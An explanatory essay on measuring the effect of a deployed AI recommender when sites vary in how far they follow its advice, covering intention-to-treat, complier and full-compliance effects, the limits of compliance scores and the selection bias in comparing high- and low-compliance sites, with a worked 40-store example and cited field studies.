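# Measuring the effect of a deployed AI system when sites choose how far to use it

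## A recommender, its sites and the effects one might measure

An AI recommender is software that proposes a decision and leaves a person to make it. It might suggest how many loaves a shop should bake or how to divide a shipment of medicine among clinics. An organisation often gives the same recommender to many sites at once. A site is the unit, such as a store, hospital or district, that receives the system and decides how far to use it. Evaluating the system means working out how much some outcome, such as sales or patients' access to treatment, changed because of it.

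Measuring the effect would be fairly simple if every site followed the system's recommendations. A site's compliance, or adherence, is the share of recommendations it follows, and a decision that departs from a recommendation is an override. Compliance varies a great deal. The fashion retailer Zara tested a system for recommending clearance markdowns in 2008 and saw revenue rise by almost 6%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that when Zara rolled the system out in 2010, managers often ignored its advice, and franchises followed only 46.4% of the recommendations before Zara changed how the system displayed them. The paper also cites the case of a consumer electronics company whose experts, a year after getting an inventory system, overrode it more than 80% of the time. Compliance was much higher in Sierra Leone, where the government uses a recommender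 to allocate free medicines among health facilities. District pharmacists could override it, but *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.89 to 1 between what the system recommended and what the districts did, where 1 is a perfect match.

Individuals vary as widely as sites do in how much they use AI. In a US survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) found that for most work tasks, fewer than half of the people who do the task use generative AI for it.

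### One store, two outcomes

In a given week, a store would have some level of sales with the system and some level without it. Statisticians call these two quantities potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the system's effect on that store in that week. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without random assignment.

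Let Y(0) be a store's sales without the system, and Y(a) its sales when it has the system and follows a share *a* of the advice. If the manager follows 80% of the advice, the system's effect on the store's sales is Y(0.8) − Y(0). If the manager followed all of it, the effect would be Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody can observe both terms of such a difference, because the store either has the system that week or doesn't. An evaluator has to substitute something for the missing outcome, such as the same store's sales a year earlier or the sales of a branch across town that week, though neither is an exact match. Evaluation methods differ mainly in which substitute they use and what must be true for it to be a good one.

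Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, apply the same reasoning one step earlier, to the decision. They consider the decision a doctor would make after seeing the algorithm's advice and the one the same doctor would make without seeing it, and they assume that the advice affects the patient only through the doctor's decision. If the two decisions are the same, the advice had no effect, even if the doctor seems to have followed it.

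### Forty stores with a known answer

A hypothetical chain illustrates the missing outcome. It gives all 40 of its stores a recommender for stock orders. Twenty stores (the H stores) follow 80% of the advice, and the other twenty (the L stores) follow 20%. The figures are weekly sales per store, in thousands of dollars.

| Stores | Share of advice followed | Before | After, without AI | After, with AI | True effect of having the system |
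|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 H stores | 80% | 110 | 112 | 116 | 4 |
| 20 L stores | 20% | 100 | 100 | 101 | 1 |
| All 40 | 50% | 105 | 106 | 108.5 | 2.5 |

The values in the "after, without AI" column are invented. An evaluator at a real chain would not have them, because every store got the system and no store was left without it for comparison. The evaluator would not have the last column either, because it depends on these values.

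Full compliance raises any store's sales by 5, and partial compliance raises them in proportion, so an H store gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 and an L store gains 0.2 × 5 = 1. The example also assumes that a store without the system makes none of the recommended decisions and that no store takes customers from another. The second assumption rules out interference, in which one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. The H stores sold more to begin with and would have grown by 2 without the system, while the L stores would not have grown.

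### What "the AI raised sales" can mean

Companies seldom say which effect they mean. Amazon credits its shopping assistant Rufus with nearly $12 billion in incremental annualised sales, Modern Retail (2026) reported, and "incremental" implies sales that would not have happened without Rufus. Amazon also says that shoppers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Retail Dive reports that about half of the users of Walmart's app have tried its assistant, Sparky, and that their average order is worth about 35% more than other customers' orders. The 60% and 35% figures compare people who use an assistant with people who don't, and somebody who opens a shopping assistant may already be closer to buying. Neither figure, as it stands, estimates any of the effects described below.

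**The effect of deployment** is the average change from giving sites the system, whatever they then do with it. Medical researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect. For the 40 stores it is 2.5, or $100,000 of sales a week across the chain. To decide whether to keep the system, the chain should compare the profit on those sales with the system's cost. The average should include stores that ignore most of the advice, since the chain pays for the system there too.

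Researchers randomly assigned nearly 6,000 shoppers at the grocery delivery firm Instacart, who pick customers' orders off the shelves, to work with or without AI guidance on where to find products. With the guidance, refund rates fell by 3.83% and productivity rose by 3.16%, according to *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds*, a summary from the operations research society INFORMS. If those figures compare everyone in one assigned group with everyone in the other, they already include workers who looked at the guidance but didn't follow it.

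Low uptake shrinks this number but does not bias it. People often call it "biased towards the null", while *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says more mildly that non-adopters "dilute the measured effect". Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) reject the word "biased" in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. They argue that however many people ignore their assigned treatment, the effect of assignment is still a correct answer to the question of what assignment did, and that it looks too small only to someone who wanted a different effect. In each of the L stores, for example, the system really does bring in just $1,000 a week.

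The effect of deployment may not be the right measure for deciding whether to *keep* a system, because going without it after a year of use may differ from never having had it. Wang and Baiocchi define the "skilling effect" as the outcome when someone loses the advice after long exposure, minus the outcome when they never had it. The value of keeping the system is the effect of deployment minus the skilling effect. Suppose a year of advice had weakened the managers' own judgement, so that switching the system off would leave average sales at 105 instead of 106. The skilling effect is then −1, and keeping the system is worth 3.5 a week, although deploying it was worth 2.5. (The example otherwise assumes a skilling effect of zero.) Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 looked at whether effects change with repeated exposure or linger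 after the advice stops.

**The effect of full compliance** is the change if a site followed every recommendation, compared with having no system. It is 5 in each of the 40 stores. A chain needs this number when deciding whether to enforce the system's use, for instance by preventing managers from editing the recommended order quantities. Enforcement would add 1 to the system's current effect in each H store and 4 in each L store, so four fifths of the extra gain would come from the L stores.

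Its close relative in medicine is the per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everybody adhered. Hernán and colleagues warn that it is commonly misread as the effect among the people who did adhere. An analysis that keeps only those people may be biased. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) notes that per-protocol and intention-to-treat estimates answer different questions, and that the per-protocol one usually needs stronger data and assumptions.

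Enforcement also needs a rule about exceptions. Hernán and colleagues describe a drug trial whose protocol tells participants to stop treatment if they suffer serious side effects. A participant who stops for that reason is still following the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is not. A chain would have to say whether a manager may refuse a delivery of ice cream when the freezer has broken. "Follow every recommendation" and "follow every recommendation unless the freezer is broken" are separate policies and may have different effects. Some organisations do not want enforcement at all. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca note that Zara made a strategic decision to let managers deviate.

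**The complier effect**, which economists call the local average treatment effect, is the average effect among the units whose behaviour the assignment changed. A unit can be a person, a site or a single decision. Wang and Baiocchi use decisions, and single out those where a person would have decided differently from the recommendation without seeing it but follows it when it is shown.

In the 40 stores, the natural unit is also the individual decision. Deployment changed half of all decisions (80% in H stores, 20% in L stores) and raised average sales by 2.5, so the complier effect is 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5 for each full store's worth of advice followed. If every store receives the same number of recommendations, 80% of the followed recommendations are in H stores, so the estimate mostly reflects the effect in those stores.

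The choice of unit matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with the complier effect as a check. In its sample definition, a person complies by using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. If a similar cut-off were applied to the share of advice followed, none of the 40 stores would be a complier, even though the system is bringing in $100,000 a week.

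When few people take up an offer, the complier effect can be many times the effect of deployment. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, which only 17.1% of them used. Among patients who used the chatbot because they had access, the chance that a visit ended in a prescription fell by 27 percentage points, about five times the drop across everyone offered access. A health service budgeting for the chatbot would want the smaller number, while the chatbot's designers would be more interested in the larger one.

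A big gap between the two effects does not always come from low uptake, though. In Sierra Leone, Chung and colleagues estimated that deployment raised consumption of the allocated medicines by 19%, and that the effect among compliers was 37%. Compliance was close to 0.9, and correcting for it raises the 19% to only about 21%. The underlying estimates are almost identical, at 0.116 and 0.115 standard deviations of consumption, but they were converted into percentages differently. The 19% is relative to estimated average consumption without the system, whereas the 37% is a simple average of the percentage changes for each product, in which products with low and erratic consumption weigh heavily.

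The complier effect helps determine whether and how to improve the advice. An average gain of 2.5 could come from advice that adds 5 when stores follow it, which they do half the time, or from advice that adds 2.5 and that they always follow. The first system needs a better way to get managers to follow its advice, and the second needs a better algorithm. If the complier effect is near zero, the advice people accept is no better than what they would have done anyway, and pressing them to accept more of it would be premature.

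Designers can also improve advice by allowing for people who will ignore some of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) accounts for the expected level of adherence when optimising recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several algorithms in a hiring experiment. One would be optimal if people followed every recommendation. Others allowed for selective compliance, in which people always make their own choice about engineering candidates and accept the advice on everyone else. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, found that workers at a vending machine business were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock, but became more willing when the algorithm used their own forecasts as an input.

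Hernán and colleagues consider effects like this one a poor guide to action, because nobody can identify in advance the individuals who would comply, so a decision maker cannot treat only them. That objection seems decisive when the choice is whether to keep or scrap a system. It has less force for someone trying to repair the advice, who can learn something from the average result of the decisions the advice changed.

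In the 40 stores the complier effect and the effect of full compliance are both 5, but only because the example makes every recommendation equally good. If the managers had instead overridden exactly the worthless recommendations, every sales figure in the table would be the same, the effect of deployment would still be 2.5 and the complier effect would still be 5. But the effect of full compliance would be 2.5, so a chain that locked the order quantities, hoping to double its gain, would gain nothing more. If the overridden recommendations had been harmful, locking the quantities would reduce sales.

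## What compliance scores record and which sites comply

A company that gives its stores a recommender can log what the system recommended and what each manager then did. The usual compliance score is the share of cases in which the two match. But a match doesn't show that the advice had any effect, because the manager might have made the same decision anyway. The 40 stores avoid this problem only because the example assumes that they would make none of the recommended decisions without the system. Real managers would often make good decisions without being advised to.

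### Agreement the advice did not cause

McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, classify decisions by what a person would do if the system recommended acting, recommended not acting, or displayed nothing. A person who *ignores* the system makes the same choice in all three cases. One who *complies* does what the system recommends, and one who *defies* it does the opposite. In the fourth class, *change*, the person makes one choice when the system displays nothing and the other choice when it displays either recommendation.

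McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can only move a decision towards what it recommends. This rules out defying and changing, which would both be strange responses to a sensibly designed system. Each decision depends only on what the person would choose without a recommendation and whether they would follow one. For example, if the system recommends that a store order an extra crate of milk, the order depends on whether the store would have ordered it anyway and whether it would follow the recommendation.

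| Manager's own choice | Response to the advice | What happens | Counts as compliance? | Did the advice change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Ignores | Orders | Yes | No |
| Order | Complies | Orders | Yes | No |
| Don't order | Ignores | Doesn't order | No | No |
| Don't order | Complies | Orders | Yes | Yes |

A mismatch means the manager wanted something else and ignored the advice. A match could come from any of the other rows, and the advice made a difference in only one of them.

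This can distort comparisons between sites. Suppose each of the 40 stores gets 100 recommendations a week. An H manager has good instincts, so would have made 60 of the recommended decisions without the system, and makes another 20 because of it. An L manager would have made none of them without the system and makes 20 because of it. The scores are still 80% and 20%, but the system now changes 20 decisions a week in every store. If each changed decision adds $50 of sales, as in the original example ($5,000 for 100 decisions), every store gains $1,000 a week.

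The model in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* helps to separate the quantities. In it, a person follows the algorithm with probability θ and otherwise does what they did before. Let *b* be the share of recommendations that the old habits would have matched anyway. If people are no likelier to follow advice they already agree with, then

score = θ + (1 − θ)*b*

and the advice changes a share θ(1 − *b*) of decisions. For the H managers with good instincts, *b* is 0.6 and the score is 0.8, so θ is 0.5 and the changed share is 0.2. The same manager has a compliance score of 80%, follows the algorithm 50% of the time and makes a different decision because of it 20% of the time.

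An evaluator therefore needs to estimate *b*, either from decisions the sites made before the system arrived or by withholding the advice on some decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that withholding a recommendation may itself affect people who have the system, so they may not choose as they would have if the system had never existed. People's responses also depend on the whole pattern of recommendations. For example, a hiring manager may ignore a "hire" recommendation from a system that recommends almost everybody. A score from one version of a system may therefore not apply to the next.

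Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that they never see the price a Zara manager would have set without the system, so they can't tell whether a matching recommendation persuaded the manager or only coincided with a price the manager already had in mind. In the winter 2010 clearance sales, the median markdown that the system recommended was zero, so it advised leaving the price alone in at least half of cases. A manager who never changed a price would therefore have had a compliance score of at least 50%, higher than the franchises' 46.4%.

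In one large mid-Atlantic US city, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these cases and found that judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of them, a compliance rate of 82%. But the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases, so a judge who released every defendant without reading the recommendation would have had a slightly higher rate.

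The advice changed far fewer decisions. At the point where the recommendation switches from release to detain, the release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points. If no judge defies the system, roughly 14 in 100 decisions near that point depended on which recommendation the judge saw. That share may be too high, because the risk score on the judge's report also rises there.

### Matches, amounts and counts

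A yes-or-no compliance score treats a price that is off by a cent the same as one that is off by half. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore also measure the gap between the manager's price and the recommended one, as a percentage of the recommended price. Managers of countries where Zara owns the stores deviated in 39.0% of cases, and their average gap, counting matches as zero, was 11.6%. Franchise managers deviated in 53.6% of cases, and their average gap was 17.2%. Franchise managers complied less by both measures, but a change in one measure need not come with a change in the other. When franchise managers had more prices to set in a product group, they deviated slightly less often, but the size of their deviations did not clearly change.

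Stock orders are harder to score because an order has a date as well as a quantity. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, an abstract about a field experiment with automatic reordering, describes managers who delayed recommended orders, placed orders when the system recommended none, and inflated the quantity when they did follow a recommendation. A score based only on whether the manager placed each recommended order would count an inflated order as full compliance and miss every order placed without a recommendation.

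Evaluators can instead measure overlap, as with the medicine allocations in Sierra Leone. Overlap sensibly gives credit to sites that nearly follow the advice, but two reasonable plans will overlap a lot even when made independently. Suppose a system recommends splitting 100 boxes of a drug 50, 30 and 20 among three clinics, and the district ignores it and repeats last year's split of 40, 40 and 20. The plans have 40, 30 and 20 boxes in common at the three clinics, so the overlap is 0.9. High overlap is evidence that the advice changed something only if the old allocation was quite different from the recommended one.

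Some systems answer questions but make no recommendations that a decision could match. Companies that deploy these systems tend to count uses instead, which takes even less work than scoring compliance and produces a number that is easier to inflate.

### A target of 200 queries a month

For *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues had access to the text and time of every query that employees sent to an internal AI assistant at a large Chinese medical-device company. The assistant could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. It opened to about 5,000 non-production staff in March 2025, and by the end of the month only 14.8% of them had tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees received a formal warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated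 failures.

By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used the assistant at least once, but many were clearly just trying to meet the target. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Each working day in the first half of a month accounted for about 3% of that month's queries, and each of the last few days for 7–8%. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of queries as low quality because they either repeated one of the employee's earlier queries word for word or were unrelated to work. A language model classified queries as work-related or not, and its labels agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 1,000. Reworded repeats would have passed the repetition test, so 31% may be too low.

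In July, after staff complained about the burden, headquarters cut the target from 200 to 100. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as binding, and others took it as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, eight more switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing 200 in December. Gong and colleagues compared employees in branches that had switched with employees in branches that had not, controlling for lasting differences between employees and for company-wide changes.

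The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Low-quality queries accounted for about 26 of the 29. Non-repeated, work-related queries fell by less than 3, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero, and queries with the top score for relevance to the job increased. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the salespeople, the only employees whose individual output Gong and colleagues could see.

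The sales figure comes from just over 500 people in eight branches, but it held up when Gong and colleagues left out each branch in turn. They can't tell whether sales rose because people wasted less time on filler queries, used the assistant better or avoided the rush at the end of the month. A head office that ranked branches by query volume would have given lower ranks to those where sales were improving. The data also don't show whether anybody acted on the assistant's answers, so even an accurate count of work-related queries wouldn't directly measure compliance.

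No chain has set a compliance target for the 40 stores. If one did, a manager who wanted to reach 80% with little effort could accept every trivial recommendation and keep overriding the important ones.

### What makes people comply

Even an accurate compliance score doesn't show why some sites comply more than others. If the reason also affects the outcome, it is a confounder, and comparing high-compliance with low-compliance sites will mix its effect with the system's.

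At Zara, managers deviated from the system partly out of habit. They had always cut a price when the stock looked likely to outlast the clearance season, and they kept doing so even though the system aimed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that a set of products would take to sell out raised the probability of a deviation by 2.3% and the average size of deviations by 10.8%. Products with high compliance were therefore to some extent the ones customers already wanted, and how fast clothes sell also affects revenue.

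Zara also changed compliance by changing what the system displayed. From summer 2011 the system showed the revenue measure it was maximising, which made no clear difference. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the previous year, and franchises' compliance rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. Compliance rose by 15.3 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by 4.7 among the most compliant quarter. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, since people with unusually low or high scores in one season tend to score nearer the average in the next. A new number on a screen doesn't affect what customers want, so this driver of compliance is less of a worry than slow-selling stock. But a manager who can see last year's revenue may also set better prices when overriding the system, so the display could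 affect the outcome directly.

The vending-machine workers Kawaguchi studied avoided using the algorithm's advice on which drinks to stock at busy machines and used it mostly at machines with volatile sales. Busy machines sell more regardless of who chooses the drinks, so comparing sales at machines where workers followed the advice with sales at the others could make good advice look useless or even harmful.

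High performers were also more likely to ignore the advice, according to a summary of the experiment from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2022). Workers said the extra work was their main reason for not following it. Once the algorithm was changed to use workers' own sales forecasts, high performers became more likely than other workers to follow the advice.

Convenience-store managers sometimes override ordering recommendations because they expect demand to rise. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced a simple reordering system, based on a moving average of past sales, in only some of its stores. The system improved service levels by 2.9% without extra inventory or any harm to sales, and it cut the time managers spent on ordering by 36.5%. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in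 larger quantities than the system recommended, and they said in interviews that they expected increases in demand it had not yet detected. They tended to postpone recommended orders for slow-moving items because they feared having too much stock left over. The demand that managers expect therefore affects both their overrides and later sales, so a product could sell well after an override simply because the manager had foreseen the demand.

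*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* also reports a "compliance trap", in which managers complied least when the algorithm was most precise and following it would have helped most. They complied more when demand was hard to forecast, which is also when their own judgement was most valuable, probably because people hand over difficult decisions and keep the easy ones. The predictability of demand affects both sales and the value of the advice, so the average gain from followed recommendations could be well below the gain available from the ignored ones.

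Some overrides come from costs that the system leaves out. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, supermarket managers regularly moved automated orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones, which spread out the work of handling stock. Sales also depend on the day of the week, so an evaluator who compared days when managers followed the orders with days when they altered them would be comparing days on which sales tend to differ anyway.

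Occasionally, what drives compliance has little to do with the outcome. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual compliance soon afterwards. An election date has no obvious direct effect on whether a defendant turns up in court. Pretrial misconduct barely changed when the judges complied more.

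### Overriders who know something

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* tests whether bail judges' overrides are mistakes by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rates as least risky. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. The comparison holds the release rate fixed because a judge who is more lenient than the algorithm will see more misconduct even if the judge is no worse at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

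A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues used the court's near-random assignment of judges to cases to estimate this. Because the judges see similar mixes of defendants, comparing those who release more with those who release fewer shows how misconduct changes as the release rate rises. Extending that pattern to a release rate of 100% among defendants below a given risk score gives an estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including those whom judges detained. The method works only if that extrapolation is sound and judges care only about misconduct, which is all the law allows them to consider.

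On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. In a survey, the 10% who beat the algorithm put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm uses. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

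The better and the weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so compliance scores would not have distinguished the two groups. In other settings, better users may even score lower, as they would have at the vending-machine company, where the best workers at first ignored the advice most.

The value of an override can also depend on the product. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* cites a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants overrode the system 71.24% of the time. Their overrides reduced profit overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where the system had little history to learn from.

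## Why high-compliance sites look better than the system made them

Once every site has the recommender, the easiest way to judge it is a compliance-stratified comparison. The evaluator subtracts the average outcome of the low-compliance sites from that of the high-compliance sites and treats the gap as the system's effect. Among the 40 stores, the H stores follow 80% of the advice and sell 116 a week each, while the L stores follow 20% and sell 101. The gap is 15, six times the true effect of deployment, which is 2.5.

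### Taking the gap apart

A store's sales with the system are its sales without it plus whatever the system adds. If following a share *a* of the advice brings that share of the full benefit, then

Y(*a*) = Y(0) + *a* × τ

where τ (tau) is the effect of full compliance, Y(1) − Y(0). Averaging this over each group of stores and subtracting gives

gap = difference in sales without the system + difference in effects received

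The effect on each group is its average value of *a* × τ, which is 0.8 × 5 = 4 for the H stores and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for the L stores.

| | H stores | L stores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales without the system | 112 | 100 | 12 |
| Effect received | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sales the evaluator sees | 116 | 101 | 15 |

The 12 is selection bias. It comes from which stores chose to comply, and it would exist even if the chain had never bought the system. The H stores already sold 10 more than the L stores before the system arrived, and the other 2 appeared because the H stores were growing anyway.

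If head office treated the $15,000 as the effect of higher compliance, it would expect to gain $300,000 a week by getting the 20 L stores to comply as much as the H stores do. It would actually gain $3,000 per store, or $60,000 a week.

The split into 12 and 3 does not depend on benefits rising in proportion to compliance, since each group's effect is whatever the system added there. The example uses proportional benefits for simplicity, but real systems may not work that way. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* shows that when one decision affects the next, even rare departures from the advice can lead to far worse results than either the old habits or full compliance. For example, if a system recommends ordering extra charcoal this week and discounting it next week, a manager who does only the first is left with too much charcoal.

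### The low group has the system too

The L stores also have the recommender. They follow a fifth of its advice and gain 1 from it, so subtracting their sales from the H stores' sales also subtracts that gain. If the two groups would have sold the same without the system, the gap would be 3, which is the effect of moving from 20% to 80% compliance. This is close to the effect of deployment only because of the numbers in this example. If the H stores followed all the advice and the L stores 60% of it, the effect of deployment would rise to 4 and the gap would shrink to 2. If every store followed all the advice, the effect would be 5 and there would be no gap.

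The system can also influence managers who override it. For example, a manager who planned to order 20 crates might order 30 after seeing a recommendation of 40.

Comparisons of people who do and don't use an AI tool have a similar problem. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studied how Microsoft engineers used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, over 43 weeks. It excluded engineers who never used Copilot, on the assumption that they were probably using another assistant. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied newer tools that carry out programming tasks semi-autonomously. Microsoft's engineers had already had access to other forms of Copilot for several years, so those who did not take up the new tools were not working without AI either.

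### A dose that nobody assigned

Each manager in the chain chooses how far to comply with the system, so the high-compliance H stores and the low-compliance L stores may differ in what they would have sold without it and in how much they stand to gain from it. A drug trial that assigns doses at random avoids this problem because patients on different doses are alike on average.

Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, analyze the effect of the second difference. Comparing high-dose and low-dose units mixes the effect of the extra dose with any difference in how the two groups would respond to the *low* dose. Suppose that full compliance would add 6 in each H store but only 1 in each L store, and that all 40 stores would have sold the same without the system. The H stores gain 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and the L stores gain 0.2 × 1 = 0.2,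 a gap of 4.6. An evaluator who divides this gap by the difference in compliance, 0.6, concludes that full compliance adds about 7.7, more than it would add in any store. At 20% compliance the H stores would already have gained 1.2, or 1 more than the L stores, and the evaluator wrongly attributes that 1 to the extra compliance.

Checking that the two groups had similar trends before the system arrived would not reveal this problem, because no site was using the system then. Callaway and colleagues make this point for the general case.

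Managers may well know where a change will help. *Identifying and Eliminating Potentially Harmful Forms of Workplace Control* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, not involving AI, in which a German bakery chain removed two time-consuming checklists from a randomly chosen half of its stores. Before the draw, regional managers predicted which of their stores would benefit. Removing the checklists increased sales, and all of the gains were in the stores the managers had picked. If store managers can make similar predictions about a recommender, those with the most to gain will tend to follow it most.

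### How better stores come to comply more

Several mechanisms could produce the 12, and a real chain may have all of them at once.

The most obvious reason is good management. A manager who goes through the recommended orders every morning probably also checks the shelves, trains the staff and keeps accurate stock records, all of which raise sales without the recommender. In *Managers and Productivity in Retail*, Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson (2023) used managers' moves between stores at two large retail chains to separate the manager's contribution from the store's, and found that managers accounted for a large share of the variation in store productivity. According to Chicago Booth Review's *A Good Boss Can Boost Team Productivity* (2023), replacing a weak manager with a good one can do as much for a four-person team as hiring another worker.

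Individual users show the same tendency. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) finds that early adopters at one software company were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than other developers before they started using AI. Motivation also matters, though it is harder to see in company records than past output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that intrinsic motivation to work strongly predicts adopting generative AI. Drug researchers call this problem healthy-adherer bias. People who reliably take preventive medicines also tend to have healthier habits, which makes the medicines look better than they are (*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*).

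Good results can also cause compliance. Suppose two identical stores each follow 20% of the advice. A housing estate opens next to one of them, and its sales rise by 12. Head office allots staff hours according to sales, so that store gets more staff, and its manager now has time to follow 80% of the advice. The busier store has both higher compliance and higher sales, and the sales gap would be at least 12 even if the advice were worthless. The study by He and colleagues has a similar problem. Developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use may be a result of high output as much as a cause. Measuring use only up to the previous month stops this month's output from inflating the measure, but a developer who was productive last month is likely to be productive this month too.

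Keen sites often get extra help. If a store's manager asks for training on the recommender, head office might send a trainer for two days who also reorganises the stockroom and notices that the bread is on the wrong shelf. Sales rise by 2 because of the visit and compliance rises because of the training, so comparing stores by compliance would wrongly attribute the 2 to the advice. The 2 belongs in the effect of the whole programme if the chain plans to send a trainer to every store, but not if it plans to send only the software.

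Support of this kind is hard to separate from the people who receive it. At Microsoft, engineers whose direct manager had recently used GitHub's new command-line tool had 82% higher odds of trying it. Where more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager had used it, the odds were 216% higher than where none had. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cannot tell whether the engineers influenced one another or whether similar people work together. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca explain that Zara made its price recommender compulsory in countries where it owned the stores, and that the managers who set those prices all worked at headquarters in Spain. Franchises could ignore the system, and their managers worked separately. This may partly explain why franchises complied less, but any difference in revenue between the two groups could also reflect differences between company-owned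 and franchise businesses.

Some advice is easier to follow when things are going well, as it was for Zara's managers when clothes were selling fast. A grocery store manager might accept every order the system suggests in a normal week, but override most of them when the freezer breaks or a closed road delays deliveries. Sales drop that week because of the freezer or the road, and the overrides may have been right.

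Sites that abandon the tool can disappear from the data. Suppose the system raises the weekly outcome by 4 in ten stores and lowers it by 4 in ten others, and managers in the second group switch it off after a month. Their compliance logs end, so an evaluator who analyses only stores with complete logs finds an effect of 4. The average effect across all 20 stores was zero in the first month and is 2 now. Even where a tool does no harm, the people who keep using it are not typical of those who try it. Microsoft engineers who had merged the most code before the new tool arrived had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it than those who had merged none.

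Drop-out can also make a tool look worse. The research group METR (2026) ran an experiment in which software developers submitted their own tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing people and tasks were probably those AI would have helped most. METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% among developers from an earlier study and by 4% among new recruits, both with wide margins of error, and concluded that the true speed-up was probably greater.

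Finally, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off for "high compliance". They can try 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, or compare the top quarter of stores with the bottom quarter, and report whichever gives the biggest gap. If the system did nothing and compliance were unrelated to store quality, one test at the usual 5% level would show a statistically significant difference by chance one time in 20. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Tests of different cut-offs on the same stores are not independent, so the true chance would be lower than 23% but still above 5%.

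Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted an engineer as having kept the tool if they used it on at least 5 of their first 14 days. They called this threshold somewhat arbitrary and repeated the analysis with 3 and 7 days. Choosing the cut-off in advance is better still. Neither precaution deals with the other mechanisms, because better stores will be above almost any cut-off.

### When the comparison makes the system look worse

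All of this assumes that the stores that comply most would have done better anyway, but they might have done worse. In the 40 stores, the gap is 3 plus the difference in sales without the system, so it exceeds the true effect of 2.5 unless the H stores would have sold at least 0.5 less than the L stores. If they would have sold between 0.5 and 3 less, the comparison understates the effect, and if they would have sold more than 3 less, the system appears to reduce sales.

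This could happen if the two groups' sales without the system were swapped. The stores that follow 80% of the advice now have inexperienced managers and would have sold 100 without the system. The stores that follow 20% have experienced managers who trust their own judgement, and would have sold 112. With the system, the first group sells 104 and the second 113. Every store sells more, and the effect of deployment is still 2.5, but comparing the two groups gives −9. A head office that relied on this comparison would scrap a system that brings in $100,000 a week.

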